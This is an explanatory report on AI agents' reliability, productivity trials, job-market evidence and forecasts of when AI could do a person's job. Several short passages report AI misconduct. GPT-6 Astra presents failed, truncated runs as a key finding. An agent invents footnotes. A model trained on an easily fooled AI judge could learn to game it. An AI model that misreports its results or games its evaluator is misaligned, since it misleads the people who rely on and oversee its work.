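### Why average accuracy can hide unreliable agents

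Two agents that both succeed 80 percent of the time can be very different to work with. Suppose one always completes the same eight tasks out of ten and fails the other two. An employer can learn to give those two to a person. The other agent completes each of the ten tasks in four attempts out of five, so any result might be wrong and somebody has to check them all.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference separately from accuracy. If an agent completes a task in a share *p* of its runs, its consistency on that task is

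(2*p* − 1)²

Consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. In the example, the two agents are equally accurate, but the predictable one has an average consistency of 1 and the other has 0.36.

The researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task. The models date from early 2024 to mid-2026. Accuracy rose substantially over that period, but consistency remained low even in the newest models. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem and doesn't always use the same one.

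The study's overall reliability score combines an agent's consistency, how well it judges its chances of success, and how well it copes with changed conditions. The score rose moderately on the customer service tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that failed to respond, but many had more trouble when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. These results cover only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, so other setups might do better.

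The newest models broke the rules of the customer service task much less often than earlier ones, and their violations were mostly minor. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues leave violations out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare but disastrous mistake.

Other researchers have begun to report consistency too. For agents that operate a desktop, *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) separates the average success rate from the share of tasks completed on every run. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that financial firms set minimum results in advance and test agents against them repeatedly. It also keeps the measures separate, so a high success rate can't make up for breaking rules.

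An agent needs to be more reliable when no one checks its output. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone. This helps explain why programmers adopted AI widely before companies could trust it to work unattended.

### Will the gap between checkable and open-ended work last?

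Some of these failures look like engineering problems that developers can fix. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the remaining problems with code quality, and doesn't interpret its review results as evidence of a fundamental limit. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that calibration and rule-following improved because developers trained for them. If so, consistency might also improve once developers train for it.

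Others expect the unevenness to continue. In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the reliability study, wrote with Rishi Bommasani of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Recent results partly support this view, since AI has solved famous mathematical problems while still failing most of the freelance projects. But the freelance score has also risen quickly, so AI can still be improving at open-ended work while the gap widens.

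Progress on open-ended work depends heavily on whether developers can build a reliable judge for it. Epoch AI points out that people can recognize a strong philosophical argument without being able to prove it correct. If an AI could recognize good work as reliably, its verdicts could be used as training rewards in fields such as legal writing and financial modeling. So far, AI judges are easy to fool. The one the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects accepted far more of the newer models' work than people did. A model trained on that judge's verdicts for interior design could learn to produce attractive pictures of rooms it had not properly designed.

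Judges should improve along with the models. That would help most with work whose quality is visible in the finished product, such as a floor plan or a contract. It would help less with a business strategy, because even an expert may not know whether the strategy is good until the company has tried it.

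## Has AI made workers more productive or cost jobs so far?

AI probably makes many programmers faster by now, but nobody has a good measurement of how much. The effect is harder to find in company accounts, where most firms still see no change in profit, and hardest to find in the labor market. US payroll records show no widespread job losses, although employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

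### The trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, that needed doing on open-source projects they contributed to. METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each of the 246 tasks, with even odds. When AI was allowed, the programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

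The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. They had expected it to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent. Outside experts also predicted savings, with economists estimating 39 percent and machine learning experts 38 percent.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped programmers, but they had weaknesses that Becker and colleagues tried to avoid in METR's trial. One found a 56 percent speed-up in building a very simple web server, which is unlike most programming and probably resembles a lot of the models' training data. Studies of real work found that output rose by 14 to 51 percent, but they measured it by things like lines of code, which AI can increase without getting more done. In METR's trial, programmers defined each task before learning whether they could use AI on it, so wordier code didn't count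 as extra work.

The conditions were difficult for AI. The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, so they knew the code well. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes. Only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor before. The estimate was also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or newer models.

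The slowdown finding is out of date because the tools have changed so much. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more today, since much of the evidence on AI and productivity comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

### Why METR couldn't repeat the trial

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. This time AI seemed to help. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers took 18 percent less time with AI and the new recruits 4 percent less. But both intervals include zero, ranging from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning programmers and from 15 percent less to 9 percent more for the new recruits.

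METR thinks the true savings were larger, because programmers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

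For example, suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI saves one hour on each of the first five and nine hours on each of the others, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 50. If the programmer submits only the first five to the trial, the researchers will find a saving of 10 percent instead of 50.

Some programmers didn't finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If those were the slowest tasks, leaving them out made working by hand look faster than it was, which again understated how much AI helped. Time was also hard to measure when programmers used agents, because they often worked on something else while an agent was running.

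METR considers its results a probable lower bound on the gain and very weak evidence of its size. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and found a 6 percent speed-up overall, but 12 percent on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The programmers could therefore tell, at least roughly, where AI would help, which supports METR's view that the tasks they held back would have raised the average speed-up.

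In a later summary, METR concluded that newer models make programmers materially faster. The second trial tested tools from late 2025, and agents can now complete much longer tasks, so the gain is probably larger today.

METR is considering other designs, including a short, intensive experiment with higher pay, so that fewer people refuse to work without AI. Another design would assign each programmer to use AI for all their tasks or for none. That would prevent people from picking which tasks to submit, but it would deter even more of those who rely on AI from taking part.

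### Speed and value

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how much time AI saves on particular tasks. People can work much faster without producing much more value, because they use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but isn't important to the project.

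Suppose the dashboard would have taken 40 hours by hand and takes two with AI. The researcher spends the other 38 hours of the week on the usual work, at the usual speed. The week's output would have taken 78 hours without AI, so the researcher is 1.95 times as fast. But if the dashboard is only as useful as three hours of the usual work, the week's output is worth 41 hours instead of 40, a gain of 2.5 percent. The gain in value can also exceed the gain in speed, when AI makes it possible to do something valuable that was previously out of reach.

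Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their speed and the value of their work. The respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers. In the results, published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates for value were lower, with AI making their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR phrased the question. One version asked how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them.

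When METR used the same wording for all three dates, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The 1.3 figure covers the period of METR's original trial, in which AI slowed programmers down. The trial studied a different group, so both results could be right, but the contrast is a reason for caution.

METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures of value. METR could examine published work by two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI. METR still considers the median answers plausible estimates of the true gain.

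The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of a month's salary to keep access to AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and some respondents offered more than their entire estimated pay. Employers also receive most of the benefit when an employee gets more done, so an employee's offer is a poor measure of what AI is worth.

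Fewer recent experiments have covered other professions. Becker and colleagues cite earlier studies outside software that found substantial productivity gains. Experiments have tended to find that AI helps less experienced workers most. But METR notes that most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, when AI could do much less on its own.

In a newer trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. Laboratory work depends on practical skill as well as knowledge, so this result doesn't show that AI would fail to help a beginner with office work.

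### What companies report

Estimates of how widely AI is used at work depend heavily on whether a survey counts businesses or employees, and on how often someone must use AI to be counted. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing. These figures count a corner shop as much as a bank. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.

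In early 2026, two-thirds of companies in France with 20 or more employees were using generative AI, according to a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms in manufacturing, construction and services (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Among companies with 500 or more employees, the share was over 80 percent. Both figures include firms that were only experimenting. Companies mainly used AI in support functions.

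Only 31 percent of the French companies that used AI, or about 21 percent of all the firms in the survey's scope, said it had already made them more productive. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found a similar gap between use and results, with the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit unchanged at 37 percent.

McKinsey's figure doesn't show that the effect itself has stopped growing. A company whose profits rose by 1 percent because of AI last year and 5 percent this year counts the same in both years. Profits can also stay the same when productivity rises. If all of a company's competitors use the same tools, it may have to pass the savings on to customers. And if employees finish their reports an hour earlier but the company neither cuts costs nor sells more, its profits won't change.

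Genre and Parpais report that French companies expect larger productivity gains from AI over the next three years and a moderately negative effect on employment. But in a wider survey of euro-area manufacturing and services, companies that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth than others (Banque de France, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because companies that are already growing may be more willing to invest in AI. They would then expect to hire more people even if AI reduced the number they needed for a given amount of work.

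### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on jobs comes from ADP, a company that processes payroll for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent overall and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

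Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that young people's employment in the more exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, since 89 percent of the starting level is 19 percent less than 110 percent.

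The 19 percent figure is the gap between the exposed group and the comparison group, not the share of young people's jobs that AI has eliminated. If someone who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, the gap widens both because the exposed group shrinks and because the comparison group grows. Total employment among people aged 22 to 25 fell by only about 2 percent.

The gap comes from hiring. Young workers left their jobs less often than before, and departures fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Base pay in exposed occupations changed little relative to pay in other occupations, though ADP's figures leave out bonuses and shares.

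Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people do with Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use it to improve their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general downturn in office work would not obviously produce this pattern.

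### What else could explain the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. To test other explanations, they compared the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations with the change in the least exposed fifth, then adjusted for other differences between occupations. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

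| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, explains little of the gap. Adjusting for education cuts the gap roughly in half among firms followed since 2018 and by more than two-thirds among those followed since 2021, where the rest could be due to chance. This result is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which would hurt graduate occupations even without AI. But AI is also best at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect.

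The timing raises another doubt, because exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic and some decline was to be expected afterwards. By mid-2020 they had gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed occupations. They had lost that advantage by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points further, whereas a return to normal would have stopped at the old level.

ADP's customers may also be unusual, since large companies and exposed occupations make up a larger share of the sample than of the economy as a whole. In a national Census Bureau survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, not clearly different from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data over a similar period. National surveys include too few young people in each occupation to measure such a gap precisely, but the true national figure could be much smaller than ADP's.

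Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, notes that researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in other US data and in the UK.

### France, Canada and the missing office jobs

The French evidence is similar. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared occupations by how easily AI could do or assist with their tasks. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where AI could do this more easily. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that this amounts to 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at companies that use AI intensively has not changed significantly more than at others.

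Remote work also makes the French results harder to interpret. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 percent fall in junior hiring in office jobs, and points out that jobs people can do from home are also the easiest to automate. Employers might hire fewer beginners for these jobs because AI can do the work, or because beginners are hard to train remotely. In the US, Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and weaker employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result with ADP's data, and think the different data sources are responsible.

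Canada gives the clearest reason to doubt that AI is the main cause. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), a Statistics Canada study, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic, rapid population change and trade tensions with the United States. In November 2026, a newer Statistics Canada study again found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' account of the study that month.

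A general hiring slowdown could produce much of this pattern, because it hurts people looking for a first job far more than people who already have one. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment had risen in highly exposed occupations compared with others, again because people had more trouble finding jobs, not because more of them lost or left jobs. But it measured that rise from 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released.

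Almost 90 percent of Canadian companies that adopted AI said it had not changed their employment, according to Statistics Canada figures in Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. But Signal49's own research found that employers were more likely to cut junior roles because of AI.

The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the US than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to people who were never hired, and point to AI as a possible cause.

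This estimate compares the present with a projection, so it depends on whether the old trend would have continued. Companies might have hired too many office workers during the pandemic, or cut back when borrowing became expensive. The decline also began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do little office work without help. AI could still have made the decline deeper or longer.

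The fall in white-collar jobs seems to contradict the growth that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in exposed occupations. One likely reason is that they followed only companies that survived the whole period, where employment grew faster than in national statistics. The categories also differ, since not every white-collar job is highly exposed to AI.

Companies' explanations for layoffs don't settle whether AI has cost jobs. The French Treasury (DG Trésor) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that the first layoffs attributed to AI have been mainly in finance and information technology, but that companies sometimes cite AI to cover for other reasons. An executive may find it easier to tell investors that AI has made staff unnecessary than to admit that sales are weak. The paper also concludes that existing studies cannot determine AI's total effect on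 employment.

### Why the effects lag behind what AI can do

Checking AI's work uses up part of the time that AI saves, as it did for the experts who reviewed its work on GDPval. The need for checking may also help explain why beginners are affected first. A senior employee has to review a first draft whether a junior colleague or AI wrote it, so having AI write it adds little checking. But replacing the senior employee would leave nobody able to check the work.

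Time saved by one worker can also be lost to a bottleneck elsewhere in the company. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* gives the example of a writer who finishes three extra articles a week, which then wait for editors who are no faster than before. To benefit, the magazine would have to change how it edits, publish more, or employ fewer writers. Genre and Parpais similarly conclude that the main challenge for French companies is now using AI to improve their organization and performance, rather than adopting it.

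An Anthropic experiment shows how much reorganization an agent can require. The company let Claude run a small shop in its office, setting prices, ordering stock and answering customers. Employees talked it into stocking tungsten cubes and claimed discounts they weren't entitled to. The shop lost money for months, until Anthropic added a second AI as chief executive to keep the first one focused on profit. Even then, the shop gave too many refunds. Newer models would probably do better, but a company that hands a whole process to an AI still has to decide who sets the AI's goals and who watches for problems.

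Rules and responsibility also slow adoption. A doctor's office that replaces its scheduler with AI still needs the legal permissions to handle patients' records, and getting them takes as long as before, according to The Argument. A company also remains responsible for the mistakes of an AI agent that it cannot discipline or sue, so it may keep a person in charge of work that AI could do, as hospitals have done with radiologists. Software companies have adopted AI faster partly because they are used to changing their systems.

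AI is not always cheaper than hiring a person. Claude Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 for each freelance project in the Remote Labor Index and completed about 16 percent of them acceptably. If it spent the full amount every time, each acceptable result would cost about $950 before checking, compared with the $633 that clients had paid for the average project. AI can cost much less for work it does reliably. GPT-6 Astra's physics calculations, which would take an expert up to a day, cost less than $3 each.

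Making work cheaper can create demand for more of it. According to The Argument, cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers overall. The tellers spent less time counting money and more time selling the bank's services. The article also cites research in which industries highly exposed to AI added jobs about one percentage point faster than others. Higher output could therefore add enough jobs that total employment doesn't show the ones AI makes unnecessary.

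This usually depends on customers paying less. French companies expect AI to make them more productive over the next three years but don't expect their selling prices to fall significantly. If they are right, customers will have little reason to buy more, and more of the gain will go to profits or wages, or let companies employ fewer people.

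## How soon could AI do most of one person's job?

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested how much of his job AI could do by giving AI agents three pieces of Epoch's work, mostly his own. The agents failed at all three. He estimated that AI would have an even chance of succeeding at each by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029, and he expected his job to last some years longer. In November 2026 newer models still fell short of Epoch's standards.

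### Three tasks from a researcher's job

For Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), Ho chose tasks he expected to be hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes getting an agent to do each one, to match how he normally uses AI. He counted an attempt as a success only if he would have used the result.

One task was to rebuild a website where visitors can experiment with GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. The model has over 40 parameters, and the simulation can be unstable. Claude Code could consult the research paper and the existing site, and Ho told it which graphs to draw. It quickly built a working site, but many of the site's predictions were far from the real model's. Its simulated economic growth started at 5 to 6 percent a year, fell to 3 percent as automation increased, and recovered around full automation. The site also couldn't compare two sets of parameters.

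Ho also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write its own version of an article he had already published on how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. He supplied the survey data and some earlier articles as a guide to style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes without evidence. Ho then made about forty comments over two rounds, much as a colleague would. Claude added graphs and links, but the new draft still had so many small errors that Ho would rather have started again.

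The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter service. This takes Ho about two hours, mostly tedious copying and formatting. Claude, working through a browser extension, couldn't copy the whole text at once, so it read the article one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than 10,000 subscribers.

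| Task | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive model | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Publish the article on two sites | 10%, but very slowly | Mid-2028 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, yet he expected AI to take longer to master article writing. AI companies have more to gain from coding, since the US has about 1.7 million software engineering jobs with median pay of $133,000, compared with roughly 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. The quality of writing is also harder to measure than the quality of code. But many of Claude's problems came from the data analysis, the graphs and not knowing Ho's preferences, and he expected AI to improve quickly in those areas.

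Ho had no trend to extend for the article and called that forecast "vibes-based". A rough calculation for publishing gives a date close to his. The best models then had a time horizon of about six hours on software tasks. If horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent works by sight, the equivalent horizon would be 3.6 to 9 minutes. Reaching two hours would take 3.7 to 5.1 doublings. That would happen between December 2027 and August 2028 at two doublings a year, the pace Ho assumed, or between March and August 2027 at METR's more recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. But the faster pace comes from software tasks, and agents that work by sight may not be improving as quickly.

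### How the forecasts are faring

Epoch has since turned Ho's experiment into a regular evaluation. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task with no human help.

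In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision in every case. The criteria the models met may be the easy ones, so the score doesn't mean that AI is 65 percent of the way to automating these tasks.

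A single failed criterion can also make the rest of the work useless. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who relied on its report.

In November, Hong tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for employees.

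These results fit Ho's forecasts but barely test them. He gave AI at most a 10 percent chance of doing any of the three tasks by the end of 2026, so failure this year was likely even if AI progresses much faster than he expects. Epoch also didn't repeat his exact tasks. The newer tests include interactive tools and short research reports, but the October round allowed no feedback on drafts and didn't cover publishing.

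Epoch has also removed a basic chart-making task, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once AI can do them, average scores will understate progress, because only the tasks AI still fails will remain.

The website forecast is the easiest to compare with METR's trend. Ho thought the site would take a person several days, and he expected the best models to have a horizon of about one day by the end of 2026. Their horizon is already about a working week. Going by the trend alone, an agent should now have a roughly even chance of building such a site, yet the October models didn't reliably meet Epoch's standard. The two measures probably differ because a program can check the results of most of METR's tasks, while Epoch asks whether it would accept the work from an employee.

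For publishing, the evidence is more encouraging but less direct. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. AI has also become much better at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that requires long stretches of accurate clicking. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went in six months from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 percent of games at the basic difficulty. Progress like this makes it plausible that AI will manage the publishing task before mid-2028, though it would have to do so without inventing any footnotes.

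### How to test another job

Ho suggests that economists, lawyers and other professionals try the same experiment on three tasks they do regularly. Estimating how much of a whole job AI could do takes a longer list, with the hours spent on each task:

1. List a month's work and the hours each task took, using a calendar and sent messages as well as memory. Include meetings, questions from colleagues and corrections to other people's work.
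2. Give each suitable task to a current agent, along with the files and instructions a new colleague would receive. Let it work on copies and in draft accounts, so that a mistake can't reach a customer.
3. Count a task as done only if you would use the result. If it needs repairs, count the time saved after making them. If you would rather start again, count nothing.
4. Time how long it takes to check the AI's work, including the work you reject, and subtract this from the time saved. Use a clock, because the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.
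5. Note why each failure happened and when you expect AI to succeed. Try the same tasks again when a much better model comes out.

A task that comes up every week needs several attempts, since an agent may succeed once and fail the next time.

A hypothetical analyst works 40 hours a week. AI saves the analyst 10 hours of analysis and half of the 15 hours spent drafting reports, but checking its work takes 3 hours.

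| Work | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 10 | 0 |
| Drafting reports | 15 | 7.5 |
| Meetings, clients and administration | 15 | 15 |
| Checking the AI's work | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 40 | 25.5 |

AI frees 14.5 hours, or 36 percent of the week. The tasks it helps with used to take 25 hours, or 63 percent of the week, so counting all of that time as saved would greatly overstate the effect. The savings also depend on AI's reliability. If the analyst had to redo the analysis by hand one week in four, AI would free an average of only 12 hours a week, or 30 percent.

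To do most of this job, AI would have to free more than 20 hours a week. Taking over the drafting completely would free 22 hours, or 55 percent of the week, if checking still took 3 hours. But Ho expected AI to master writing last, and nobody can safely skip checking reports that go to clients.

### Why the job can outlast the list

Even if AI could do everything on the analyst's list, the job might not end, because the list describes work as it was before AI. Once a task becomes quick and cheap, something else limits how much the person can achieve. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, whose staff have mostly prepared by thinking of questions in advance. If Claude became better at thinking of questions, the quality of an episode would depend more on the host understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions. Nobody would have listed those skills as tasks to automate while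 writing the questions was the hard part.

Some of the work appears only when plans change. The Argument describes a lawyer who is about to settle a dispute between siblings over a trust when the client decides to go to court instead. The lawyer now needs a new strategy and has to keep the client's confidence while working it out. A task list drawn up that morning would have included drafting the settlement, but even a perfect draft from an agent would not have helped the client.

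Ho therefore thinks that people who predict when AI will be able to do a job by reducing it to one activity will usually pick too early a date. The three tasks were only part of his work, and he hadn't looked for the parts that were hardest to automate. He expected his working days to look much the same for a year or two, with AI doing more of the smaller tasks. Between 2027 and 2029, he expected AI to take over large parts of his current work, while he spent more time managing AI systems and deciding what to work on. He expected this to continue for "a handful more years" before AI could do the whole job, which suggests the early or mid-2030s.

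### Could AI take the new tasks too?

The weak point in this reasoning is that AI might also take over whatever work comes next. The blog post *AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026) argues that if AI can do everything a person can, and do it better, then almost by definition no jobs are left for people, not even managing other AIs. It also suggests that a developer could teach AI any remaining skill by paying enough people to be recorded doing the work, then training the next model on the recordings.

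Ho would accept much of this, since he expects AI to overcome the last bottlenecks eventually. His argument is about how long that will take, and it depends on new work appearing faster than AI can learn it. Recordings would help most with work that many people already do in much the same way, and less with a problem that came up in one office this week, because there would be nobody to record solving it. By the time developers had collected examples and trained a new model, the problem might have changed.

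An agent could avoid this delay by learning on the job, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports that in July 2026, leading models showed no improvement over 30 plays of the board game Earthborne Rangers and scored far below expert humans.

However, a model may not need practice if its general abilities are good enough. Slay the Spire 2 came out only this year, so models know much less about it than about the original game. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra still won 35 percent of its games at the hardest setting. Top human players win about 95 percent. So new work doesn't automatically go to people, even if they are still better at much of it.

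Even if AI were better than people at every task, people might still have jobs. Computing power could be scarce enough that companies would save it for the most valuable work and pay people to do the rest. Some customers may also want a person, and the law may require one. But the remaining jobs might be few or poorly paid, so this is little reassurance to someone worried about their income.

### What sets the pace?

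People who expect rapid change usually start from the trend in what AI can do. AI has improved faster than cautious forecasts, including Ho's assumption of a one-day time horizon by the end of 2026. If the trend continues, AI will soon be able to do tasks that take a person months. Automated AI research could make that happen even sooner.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast society changes will be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by how quickly AI improves. This view doesn't depend on new models being disappointing. When GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cautioned that readers who had moved towards their position for that reason might have misunderstood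 it.

Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. The first takes AI's power seriously but often ignores the obstacles to using it. In their view, it includes many AI company leaders, such as those who predict a century of progress within a few years, and some of the industry's strongest critics. The second group sees the obstacles clearly but treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants technology to fit around them.

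Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They think the analysis should start with that bottleneck and then ask whether drug testing can become faster, for instance by simulating some of it on a computer. Because bottlenecks can shrink if institutions change, their position is difficult to turn into a date for any particular job.

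The two views can lead to different forecasts for the invented analyst. If a new model could draft usable reports, someone following the trend would expect the analyst's drafting hours to disappear soon afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether clients accept the reports, who is liable for mistakes, and whether the firm lets an agent read confidential files. A large bank might take years to settle these questions, while a new company with no existing procedures could settle them in weeks. If new companies then took the bank's clients, the analyst could lose the job before the bank reorganized.

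Hong and colleagues suggest instead that AI has had a limited economic effect so far because its work isn't good enough yet. They expect people to hand over each task once AI does it as well as a human. If they are right, people should soon hand over the tasks that AI already does that well. If organizations are the main bottleneck, there should be a growing backlog of tasks that AI does well enough but people still do.

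Epoch's experience with charts supports Hong and colleagues, since Epoch began automating that step once a model could usually do it. But this is an easy case, because the work is simple, a bad chart is easy to spot, and Epoch studies AI for a living. Most employers would have more to sort out before handing over a task, especially one where mistakes are expensive or hard to see.

The pace also depends on whether AI improves suddenly or gradually. In the MIT study of office tasks, it improved across many kinds of work at once, and MIT Sloan's *How will AI automation hit* concludes that this gives companies and workers time to prepare. A person who repeats the self-test every few months should then see the freed hours rise before AI can do most of the job. A sudden jump is still possible where one missing ability holds back many tasks. For example, if the analyst's AI learned to catch its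 own mistakes, the hours spent on drafting and checking could fall at the same time.

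## Which parts of AI research does AI already do?

AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies and runs many of their experiments, while people still choose the research questions. Agents can carry out a whole project when a score measures their progress, but they do much worse when they have to work out what would answer a question. Judgement is therefore the clearest remaining gap in automating AI R&D (the research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable), and the hardest part of the work to measure.

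### The work of a laboratory, in order

O\*NET, the database economists use to split occupations into tasks, is too coarse for AI research. The first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is analyzing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an engineer does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (Epoch AI, June 2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks in six categories.

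Suppose a laboratory wants its next model to make fewer mistakes when it reads long contracts. The project would pass through all six categories.

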